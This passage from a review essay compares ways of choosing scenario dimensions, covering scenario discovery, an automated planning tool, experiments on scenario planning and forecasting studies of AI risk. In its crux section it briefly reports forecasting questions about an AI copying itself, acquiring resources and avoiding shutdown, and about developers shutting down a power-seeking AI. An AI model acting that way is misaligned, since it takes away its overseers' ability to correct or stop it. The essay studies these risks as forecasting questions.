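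The irrelevance problem needs a different remedy, because maximising the differences between scenarios doesn't ensure that those differences matter to the user. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the search for difference with scenario discovery. Its method looks for a small set of model runs that shows where a proposed policy is vulnerable and also spans diverse futures. Later work on designing policies with computer models used both criteria to pick scenarios, and found more robust strategies than an analysis based on a single reference scenario. However, the gain may come from using several scenarios, regardless of how they were chosen.

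One study compared such a program with a matrix, generic archetypes and clustering of the runs. It used Schelling's segregation model, a simple simulation in which households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. The program was designed to find diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios, and it did best on all three criteria. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on diversity, but the researchers judged the program on the same criteria they had designed it to meet. The matrix also lacked the advantage it has in a workshop, where participants add knowledge that isn't in the model.

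### Stretching the outcomes

None of these counts measures how far apart a descriptor's outcomes are. A matrix with slightly faster and slightly slower AI progress as its poles gets the same score as one with a tenfold acceleration and a complete halt. Workshop facilitators normally ask for extreme but plausible outcomes. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different word would produce more extreme ones.

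The experiment involved 264 people with university degrees, recruited through an online platform. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces behind monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price, with a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other. After seeing the current value, they gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. A third of the participants gave "surprising" values, a third "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. The table shows the average distance between the high and the low value.

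| Wording | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | COVID-19 deaths, simple diagram | COVID-19 deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| **Plausible** | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| **Probable** | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

For house prices, "surprising" roughly doubled the range compared with "plausible". The effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.66 for house prices but only 0.29 for COVID-19 deaths. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference for either topic.

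The house price result is convincing, but the COVID-19 result is fragile. It comes entirely from the simple diagram. With the complex one, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". The standard deviation with the simple diagram was about 124,000 deaths, three times the average, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of the difference. Derbyshire and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the difference between the "surprising" and "plausible" COVID-19 ranges would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

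The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" barely differed. Those for "plausible" were somewhat wider for house prices (*d* = 0.27), but not significantly different for COVID-19. This is awkward for the intuitive logics tradition, which relies on plausibility to free people from thinking about odds. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants clearly distinguished surprise from the other two ideas, but some had trouble separating plausibility from probability. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that both words limit people to past experience and present knowledge.

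Participants worked alone for about 20 minutes and were not experts on either topic. In a real workshop, colleagues might discourage or encourage extreme values. Participants also didn't have to explain how their values could come about, and a pole that nobody can explain is hard to turn into a story. Anyone can widen a range by naming absurd values, so a wider range isn't automatically better.

The experiment tests how extreme people make the poles of each axis. It doesn't show which axes to choose, because everyone received the same descriptors. Asking for surprising values is therefore easy to combine with any method. A Delphi panel or a team defining outcomes for cross-impact balance could do it as easily as a workshop could.

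### Generating every outcome within reach

A program can try to produce every outcome that events could lead to, instead of a few widely different scenarios. *POLYSCENE* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this with automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. An analyst lists the actors, their aims, the actions open to them and the conditions for each action, and chooses the drivers, which are the scenario dimensions. Starting from the present situation, the program, Polyscene, searches for chains of events up to a fixed length, called the budget. It returns one chain for each combination of driver outcomes it can reach.

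In every chain, actors must have a reason for what they do and the events must be connected. The chain must also change something the user cares about, and its outcome must differ from what the user expects. Polyscene doesn't rank the chains by likelihood, so a familiar future has no advantage over an unfamiliar one of the same length.

The first case study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which allows 32,768 combinations. The program started from data for 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events, and found eight outcomes. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them. By 1 January 2026, three of the five had gone to war: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that were at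 peace in all eight outcomes had gone to war.

Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars, but random choice is a very weak baseline. The program's own starting data classed seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, and those seven included all three wars. Predicting war for all seven would have caught every war without a planning program, with two more false alarms than the program produced.

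Some of the successes are also only loose matches. The later check counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, whereas in the starting data each side had to use force at least 280 times in a week. In the scenario that contains only a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. Russia was also fighting Ukraine that month, and Polyscene finds no outcome with both wars within the five-event budget, only with a budget of seven.

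The second case study is about how disruptions on four shipping routes could affect a company's stock of parts or crude oil. With the same budget and starting date, the program found three outcomes for each route. For the Suez Canal, these include the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the blockage as a success, because they had used it to set the thresholds in their data. The program missed the production stops of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers halted European plants for lack of parts. In the model, a stop requires a long series of late deliveries, and the program didn't find a stop even with a budget of seven events.

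The program's Panama Canal scenario correctly included diverted cargo but gave a blockage as the cause. The real cause was a drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, an option the model doesn't include. A company that prepared for the scenario as written might have bought the wrong kind of insurance. None of the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz occurred, but this isn't an error, since scenarios aren't forecasts.

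The budget also favours futures that are close to the present. The eight war outcomes contain one or two wars each, and no two of them differ on more than three of the 15 pairs. Some differ on only one pair, so the set does no better than a 2×2 matrix on the measure of smallest difference. The set covers a small region thoroughly, which suits an organisation that wants to know what could happen soon. Someone who wants to question their basic assumptions about the next 20 years would need a much larger budget or a set chosen for its spread.

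Returning only one chain per outcome also discards the different ways of reaching that outcome. *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios* starts from the idea that very different societies can have the same effect on the climate, and searches a database for diverse groups of scenarios that share an outcome. A government preparing for a harmful AI incident would also want diverse scenarios with the same outcome, because an accident, a theft and a deliberate attack call for different precautions even if they do equal damage.

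Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison with later events as an illustration, not a standalone test. It shows that the program can reach some important outcomes from earlier data, but not that a workshop would have missed them, because no workshop took part. The researchers also built the model after the events, and five of the six countries they selected fought in at least one of the three wars. An analyst in 2021 might have chosen other countries or left out the actions that turned out to matter.

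Adding a workshop now wouldn't fix this, since its participants would also know what happened. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to record each method's outcomes before anyone knows the result. Even then, a few wars or blockages over five years would provide little data, so the comparison would need to cover many topics to show whether one method was better or had done well by chance.

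## Which scenarios do users understand, believe and act on?

Hardly anyone has asked users to compare scenarios whose dimensions came from different methods. Parker and colleagues came closest, in a study of scenario discovery. They interviewed experts about scenarios that people had chosen qualitatively and scenarios that an algorithm had derived from a model. Their two experiments compared only versions of scenario discovery.

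The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, or deciding what a problem includes. They thought the model-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and helped them more to understand trade-offs and choose between options. An official might therefore use a workshop's matrix to decide what a licensing law should cover, and a model-derived scenario to decide whether the law is worth its cost.

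These are the experts' impressions, and someone who finds a scenario more informative doesn't necessarily make better decisions with it. The two kinds of scenario also tend to differ in format as well as dimensions. A qualitative scenario is usually a story, while a model-derived one comes with limits on its inputs and figures for how the policy performs. The qualitative scenarios may have been easier to understand because they were stories, in which case a good writer could make the model's dimensions just as clear.

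### Axes that combine two inputs

The experiments tested *rotation*, which replaces the original inputs of a model with combinations of them. Suppose hardware progress and software progress are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a licensing law fails whenever their sum is more than 1.4. An ordinary box can only limit each input separately. A box with both inputs above 0.6 contains 78% of the failures, and 88% of the runs in it are failures. A rotated axis for total progress, with a limit of 1.4, contains every failure and no successes. It is more accurate than the box and simpler, because it has one dimension instead of two.

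Parker and colleagues found that users preferred the added accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. Hardware and software progress are similar enough that most people can imagine "total progress". If the law's failure depended on hardware progress plus the price of electricity, the combined axis would be just as accurate, but it would have no obvious name and nobody could easily picture a high value.

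This is one of the few experimental results about what makes a good dimension, and it applies beyond scenario discovery. Workshop teams that build combined axes would benefit from choosing factors that users already think of together, even if a less natural combination would explain more.

### What makes a scenario believable

Users can understand a scenario and still dismiss it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, draws on philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics to explain how people judge the plausibility of scenarios they did not help to write. In this model, their judgement depends on the scenario's storytelling and internal structure, how credible they find its source and method, and their own worldview and style of thinking. Schmidt-Scheele thinks people will use a scenario only if they find it plausible, though this alone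 is not enough.

A method for choosing dimensions could affect plausibility in several of these ways. Cross-impact balance might improve a scenario's internal structure, and its calculation might impress an engineer but put off someone who distrusts formulas. Crux-derived dimensions might seem more credible to readers who respect the experts behind them. Schmidt-Scheele's book *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020) tests some of the main hypotheses in an experiment and discusses how plausibility assessments vary across scenario methods. That variation makes it hard to rank methods by plausibility ratings. Readers who rate a computed scenario higher may be responding to the dimensions, the writing or the knowledge that a computer was involved. A researcher could isolate the effect of that knowledge by giving everyone the same scenario and changing only the description of how it was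 made.

Interviews in the Swiss energy industry show how much a scenario's source can matter to users. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo* (Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer, 2023) draws on interviews in 2019 with 22 representatives of 20 public utilities. Together they named 40 studies containing energy scenarios, and each knew of nine on average. But 13 interviewees had used three or fewer, and only two had used more than ten.

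Most interviewees didn't look for new scenarios. They heard about them from publishers, colleagues or industry associations, and relied on the publisher's reputation. Organisations with a long record of publishing scenarios, such as the International Energy Agency, Shell and BP, seemed more legitimate to them than less familiar ones. Only one interviewee reported checking which experts or organisations had contributed to a study.

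The interviewees did not choose these publishers for their neutrality. One said, "Of course, I know that Shell scenarios are biased", but added that at least the origin was clear. They considered research institutions the least biased but also the least relevant to how the energy system would develop, and used their scenarios least. This makes some sense, because a powerful organisation's scenario can reveal what it intends to do. Two interviewees used scenarios to anticipate public policy.

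Utilities without their own modelling staff often judged a scenario's credibility by how well its results matched their expectations. This is a serious problem for scenarios meant to challenge conventional thinking, because the most challenging scenario in a set will look the least credible. A reader convinced that AI progress is about to stall might dismiss a fast-growth scenario for this reason, however carefully its writers chose the dimensions.

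The interviewees also wanted long, detailed reports with plenty of numbers, although very few of them used the numbers. They often considered storylines inappropriate for presenting results. Braunreiter and colleagues suggest that these preferences may reflect the interviewees' training, often in engineering or economics. Nine interviewees thought scenarios should come with some indication of their likelihood, which writers in the intuitive logics tradition deliberately leave out.

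This is consistent with the experts finding qualitative scenarios easier to understand, because a scenario can be easy to understand without being credible. The utility representatives seem to have trusted reports partly because they were complex. Half of them thought that only people who had taken part in developing a scenario could understand how its results came about. If they are right, a workshop can give this understanding only to its own participants.

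The sample probably overstates how much utilities use scenarios, because many interviewees came from an industry association's list of people with a known interest in scenarios. The scenarios were also all about energy. Still, the interviews suggest that a comparison of methods would need to hide the publisher's name, because the name could easily influence users more than the dimensions do.

### How experts' judgements follow the scenario

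Most research on whether scenarios change decisions has used students. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, instead studied professionals in the field, including transport executives, owners of haulage companies and government planners. They held workshops at a US state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, each considering investments in freight infrastructure for the next 30 years.

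The researchers had written four scenarios by choosing two axes, as in a 2×2 matrix. They randomly assigned each participant to one scenario, keeping the mix of professions similar across scenarios. Participants read a brochure describing their scenario, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon, they saw the other scenarios and how the other groups had voted. Participants answered the same questions about the investments before the workshop, after working with their own scenario and after seeing all four.

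At the port, the experts changed nearly 70% of their 285 judgements between the first questionnaire and the last, by switching between yes and no or by becoming more or less confident. But the changes cancelled out, and average confidence stayed at 81%. Two earlier experiments with students had suggested opposite effects on confidence. In Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students gave wider ranges for their estimates after using scenarios, which implies less confidence. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

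The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After working with a single scenario at the port, experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had voted useful, and 63% of these changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments voted wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes. Experts changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain of beforehand, compared with 71% of all judgements.

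The federal agency's workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible). The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23% and the share for the most flexible from 7% to 11%.

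There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, since people rarely give identical answers when they answer the same question twice, a few days apart, on a scale with several levels of confidence. The experts had also just taken part in the votes that classified the investments as useful or wasteful. An expert who had come to like a port expansion would probably have voted for it and then rated it higher in the questionnaire, so the classification partly reflects the same changes of opinion it is supposed to explain. The statistical test for flexibility treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert supplied 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

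If judgements do follow the scenario, the choice of dimensions has practical consequences. In the AI example, a team might use growth and access as its axes, assume light regulation throughout, and ask whether to invest in a large compliance department. The department would look wasteful in all four scenarios, and participants would probably turn against it. They might consider this conclusion robust because it held in every scenario, even though it depended on the assumption of light regulation, which the team never varied.

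### Scenarios against forecasts, or against nothing

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. They used a decision support tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts and encouraged them to explore many options. Both groups explored the options in a similar way, but the scenario users more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the attention scenario users paid to the worst cases.

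A robust choice is sometimes the worse one. Suppose one fishing strategy earns 10 if the stock stays healthy and 2 if it collapses, while a robust strategy earns 6 either way. If the chance of a collapse is 10%, the first strategy earns 9.2 on average, and the robust one earns more on average only if a collapse is more likely than not. A fishing community that could not survive on 2 should still choose the robust strategy. But a ministry that spreads its risks over many fisheries might do better with the first, and scenarios could make it too cautious.

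The mechanism is probably more useful than the result for choosing dimensions. If scenarios work by drawing attention to worst cases, the set has to contain a future in which the favoured policy does badly. Scenario discovery searches for such a future directly. A workshop or a list of cruxes may also produce one, but neither guarantees it.

Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso compared people who received scenarios with people who didn't in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (2023). They recruited 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students. Everyone spent up to ten minutes choosing between two product concepts using financial and environmental figures, and then chose between two new concepts. For the second choice, 28 participants also saw how each concept would fare in two future scenarios. After each choice, participants rated their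 own decision-making, including whether it had been consistent and had taken uncertainty into account.

The table shows how the average ratings changed from the first choice to the second, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Decision practice | Without scenarios | With scenarios | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considering uncertainty** | −0.32 | +0.14 | +0.46 |
| **Weighting the criteria** | −0.09 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
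| **Avoiding bias** | −0.21 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| **Transparency** | −0.11 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| **Considering the decision's impact** | −0.16 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| **Structured approach** | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| **Examining alternatives** | +0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

The scenario group did better on six of the seven practices, but none of the differences is statistically significant. On bias, transparency and impact, the scenario group didn't improve, but either stayed the same or declined less than the others. If scenarios had no effect and the seven practices were independent, six or more would still favour the scenario group about 6% of the time. Because the same people rated all seven, the practices aren't independent, and a result this lopsided is more likely than that.

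The published p-values also don't fit the averages and standard deviations printed next to them. For the statement about assigning qualitative values to the criteria, the paper reports 0.064, which is close to significance, but the test it describes gives about 0.25. The students in each group could also talk to one another while they analysed the concepts, so their answers are not fully independent. Parolin and colleagues reasonably call the results initial evidence and recommend a larger study with better randomisation, but their closing statement that scenarios tend to produce higher-quality decisions goes further than their data allow.

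The decline in examining alternatives may be a real drawback. The scenario group had more to read in the same ten minutes, and Parolin and colleagues think this may have left it less time to consider other solutions. Any method that produces many or complicated scenarios could have the same effect on busy readers.

Another laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, measured what players did rather than how they rated themselves. Players had to change strategy to succeed in a simulation with several rounds. Analysing multiple scenarios made them more likely to make adaptive changes, because it helped them believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

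None of these studies ranks methods for choosing dimensions, because none gave comparable users two sets of scenarios whose dimensions had been chosen differently. Phadnis and colleagues compared experts' answers with their earlier ones, Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts, and Parolin and colleagues compared scenarios with no scenarios. The fishery participants, for example, might have chosen robust strategies just as often with any set that included a bad outcome, whether its dimensions came from a model, a vote or a list of cruxes.

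### A simulated contest between Delphi and scenarios

A computer simulation can compare methods under identical conditions, which is almost impossible with real organisations. Phadnis (2019), in *Effectiveness of Delphi‐ and scenario planning‐like processes in enabling organizational adaptation*, simulated organisations that must adapt to a changing environment. Some used a process like Delphi, some used one like scenario planning, and the rest combined the unaided predictions of their main decision-makers. The environment changed either gradually, from one state to another of the same type, or radically, to a state of the opposite type.

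Unaided decision-makers who relied on majority agreement did better than both formal processes in many of the simulated environments. This is less surprising given the arithmetic of voting. If five managers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. A process that leads them to influence one another can reduce the majority's advantage over a single manager, even if it makes each of them slightly better informed.

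Delphi and scenario planning both did better than unaided decisions when managers were slow to update their picture of the environment. In turbulent environments, which of the two did better depended on the cost of changing strategy. In highly competitive environments, slow decision-making could do better than fast if the situation was ambiguous enough.

These results depend on how well the simulated processes resemble the real ones. Phadnis modelled them on evidence of how people's judgements change in Delphi surveys and scenario planning. That is a sensible basis, but the evidence for scenario planning is thin and comes partly from studies without a control group. Phadnis also compared complete decision-making processes. Selecting dimensions for a set of scenarios is a different task from guiding a company's strategy, and a Delphi survey could do one well and the other badly.

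The simulation is still a useful warning about what scenarios are compared with. Most studies compare them with nothing, or compare one method with another. An organisation whose managers are well informed and think independently may not need scenarios at all, so a fair comparison should include a group that just discusses the question and votes.

### The argument over experiments

Derbyshire and colleagues call for more experiments, noting that researchers have tested few of the techniques for building scenarios and that case studies dominate the literature. They still want case studies, because these can trace how a procedure produces the effects that experiments find.

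Their ideal experiment would combine random assignment with *random sampling*, so that the participants also represent the people who normally use scenarios. In their view, no experiment on scenario planning has done both. Schoemaker asked business students about matters such as Olympic medals, without random assignment. In 2013, Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned participants to a full scenario process, a partial one or none, but their participants were also students. They found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same choice is worded differently, and that participants rated their decisions more highly.

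Sceptics object that a scenario process has its effect through the combination of its many steps, the organisation around it and the conversations between participants, so an experiment that isolates one step may remove what makes the process work. In 1977 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg raised a similar objection to laboratory studies of strategy. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test the parts of a combined treatment separately and then test the combination, without assuming that the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects.

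This reply is convincing for the choice of dimensions, because a researcher can vary that step while keeping the others the same. But if workshop dimensions are useful mainly because participants feel that they own them, an experiment in which strangers read finished scenarios will not capture that benefit. Their reactions would then be good evidence about published scenarios but poor evidence about a company's internal exercise.

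Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that no two organisations are alike, so researchers should aim for *conceptual replication*, which tests the same theory with a different procedure. They accept that a different result in a new setting doesn't refute the original one. Yet they cite the port and transport department workshops as evidence against Schoemaker's theory that scenarios affect people through the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to overrate the likelihood of detailed stories. Schoemaker objected that this misrepresented the workshop results. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that they only meant to show how each study adds to the weight of evidence, and mentioned their own experiment on the theory.

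Schoemaker has the stronger argument here. The students in 1993 gave numerical ranges for uncertain quantities, while the transport experts said how confident they were in a yes-or-no answer. A person could widen a range for future traffic and remain just as sure that a road is worth building. The workshops therefore provide little evidence for or against the theory, and a direct test like the one Derbyshire and colleagues ran is much more informative.

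Rowland and Spaniol worry that more experiments would divide the field. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that a field where everyone agrees has a bigger problem, and that disagreement could lead to better theories.

The practical objections to experiments are harder to dismiss. In *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, Salo (2023) gives the example of an experiment with groups of five people that compares few scenarios with many, quantitative uncertainties with qualitative ones, students with managers, and strangers with close colleagues. These four factors form 16 combinations, so observing each one once requires 80 people. Nobody can take part twice, because experience with one method affects how people use the next.

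The example slightly overstates the difficulty. If the researcher only wants to know whether quantitative or qualitative uncertainties work better on average, they can use all 16 groups, comparing eight with the other eight. Repeating every combination many times is mainly needed to find out whether a method works for managers but not for students. Even so, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two methods, a researcher needs about 64 groups for each method, or 640 people in total if each group has five. For a difference of a full standard deviation, 170 people would be enough. Recruiting that many managers for a day would be very expensive, which explains why researchers use students and online panels.

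Salo also points out that outcomes such as a change in someone's mental model are hard to measure, and that the value of scenarios depends on what happens afterwards. Shell's scenarios would probably not have become so famous without the oil crisis of the 1970s. In a stable industry, an elaborate scenario process might change how managers think and still be a waste of their time. Managers therefore can't use an average effect across many organisations to predict the effect on their own.

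Salo nevertheless supports more experiments, because even modest findings could improve the standard designs that practitioners use. But Salo suspects that formal methods are easier to study in experiments, since they follow more regular procedures than methods that rely on intuition and discussion. Cross-impact balance and scenario discovery could therefore gain experimental support long before anyone has tested workshops properly, even if workshops serve their users just as well.

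## Cruxes against workshop choices for AI: the nearest evidence and a test that could decide

No published study appears to have compared AI scenarios built from cruxes with AI scenarios built from a workshop's choices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends conditional forecasting questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment, and suggests combining them with scenario planning, but does not test this. The nearest evidence comes from studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which measured how informative cruxes are. Informativeness is only part of what makes a good scenario dimension.

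### Expert cruxes against popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their expert interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question. A question's score is the average share of a person's uncertainty about AI-caused extinction by 2100 that its answer would remove. The table shows the top five of each kind.

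| From expert interviews | Score | From forecasting platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Researchers succeed at "superalignment" | 0.28% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or travel | 3.55% | A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 0.27% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling every two years | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
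| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

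The averages depend heavily on a few answers. In both periods, much of the top question's score came from one superforecaster with a strong opinion. Without these two questions, the ratios would fall from nine to about six and from eleven to about four. The median interview question was still about five times as informative as the median platform question. The interview questions' advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

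The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had picked most of them from a list of 75, partly using quick forecasts by the same superforecasters, but had picked the platform questions by popularity. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't try to find questions that are informative about something else. A workshop would be a much stronger competitor because it looks for such questions when it asks which uncertainties would have the most impact. The ratio of nine is therefore weak evidence of how cruxes would do against a workshop's choices.

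The concerned experts' ratings are less favourable to the interviews. Only four to six experts rated each question, and only two of the questions they rated came from the platforms. They rated one of these lowest of the seven questions for 2030. But the other, on whether machines will match human intelligence, scored 4.2%, higher than three of the five interview questions for 2050 to 2070.

Another result from the same survey suggests that careful selection may add little. Colleagues standing in for the experts had ranked questions, and the researchers drew one of the 2030 questions at random from the lower half of that ranking. The experts rated it second of seven, while the superforecasters rated it last of the 13 interview questions. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant in either group. Any test of crux-derived dimensions should therefore include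 a random choice from the same list.

The interviews may be more useful for finding candidates than for ranking them. Questions about alignment or concrete harms made up 40% of the topics in the full interview set, but only 19% on the platforms. One member of the team also checked 31 ideas about alignment and found that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two.

### How much of the gap a crux explains

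In the debate between 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, the best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

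The debate changed the forecasts little. The concerned camp's median forecast of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The 5% figure measures how far cruxes would settle the dispute, not how much either camp would learn, so it is weaker evidence against cruxes than it seems. At least half of each camp had some question that would remove at least 5% to 10% of their uncertainty. FRI illustrates this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a yes. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. Two scenarios with such different levels of risk would be well worth writing.

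The results raise two better reasons for doubt. One is that the concerned camp's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. A team limited to two dimensions may have to use one crux from each camp, and neither camp might find the resulting matrix very informative.

The other is that most of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. The concerned camp's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The camps gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. A set of scenarios that ends in 2030 can't show this difference in timing, however well its writers choose the cruxes.

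### What the newer surveys add

FRI now surveys experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A team that takes its dimensions only from disputes may therefore miss much of what experts consider uncertain.

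Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a particular dimension matters. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, and asked economists and other groups how the US economy would develop in each case. They then divided the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario:

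- **Uncertainty within a scenario:** Individual economists' uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress made up about 79%.
- **Disagreement within a scenario:** Differences between economists about growth at the same pace of progress made up 16%.
- **Uncertainty about the scenario:** Individual economists' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress made up 5%.
- **Disagreement about the scenario:** Differences between economists about how fast AI will progress made up 0.3%.

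An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues found the opposite.

On these figures, AI capability, probably the most obvious dimension for AI scenarios, explains only about 5% of economists' uncertainty about growth. This is partly because the average economist gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. But even at a 50% chance, with all else unchanged, the share would rise only to about 8%. The figures leave out some economists. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' answers implied mathematically impossible forecasts for slow and moderate progress, either because the answers were inconsistent or because the fitted curves were wrong.

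The same dimension matters much more for catastrophic risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The effect on cybercrime was between the two. The median expert expected reported US losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

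These results also help to interpret FRI's scores. Someone who considers only slow and rapid progress, thinks them equally likely and accepts the catastrophe forecast for each would put the risk at 6%. Learning which will happen would raise that estimate to 10% or lower it to 2%, but would remove only about 7% of their uncertainty. Even important questions usually get low scores when the outcome is distant and unlikely, so a score of only a few per cent is not enough reason to reject a dimension.

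The surveys also show how quickly a crux can become outdated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

The camps are changing too. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 debate were superforecasters, but the superforecasters on the LEAP panel now expect human-level AI slightly earlier (median 2047) than the experts do (median 2050). McCaslin and colleagues' project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, while a workshop can choose its dimensions in a day. That speed is an advantage when the subject changes this fast.

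### Why an informative question can make a poor dimension

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* observes that FRI's studies examine how each of many conditions would affect the answer to one ultimate question. But a government needs scenarios for several outcomes at once, and a dimension that matters greatly for catastrophe can hardly matter for economic growth.

A good forecasting question is also often about what people will find out rather than what the world will be like, as with the METR crux. If nobody reports a self-copying AI by 2030, such systems may not exist, or the tests may have been too weak to find them. A forecaster can account for both possibilities in a single probability, but a scenario writer has to pick one, because the first story is reassuring and the second is alarming.

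A question with an unlikely answer causes a different problem when used as an axis. Superforecasters gave only a 6% chance to the event in the table's highest-scoring question, yet it would happen in half of the scenarios in a 2×2 matrix. The event would probably work better as a shock that users apply to every scenario to see whether their policy still works.

Some cruxes are also decisions that the scenarios' users will make. One question in the 2023 debate was whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve AI policies. American officials could hardly treat this as an outside uncertainty while using the scenarios to decide on the same policies, though officials in other countries could.

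### How four published sets chose their dimensions

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains a set of scenarios that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. Desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five. Each group had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The scenarios include no new UK policies, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The table shows the published scores, where 5 means high capability, open access, safe systems, heavy use or close cooperation.

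| Dimension | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
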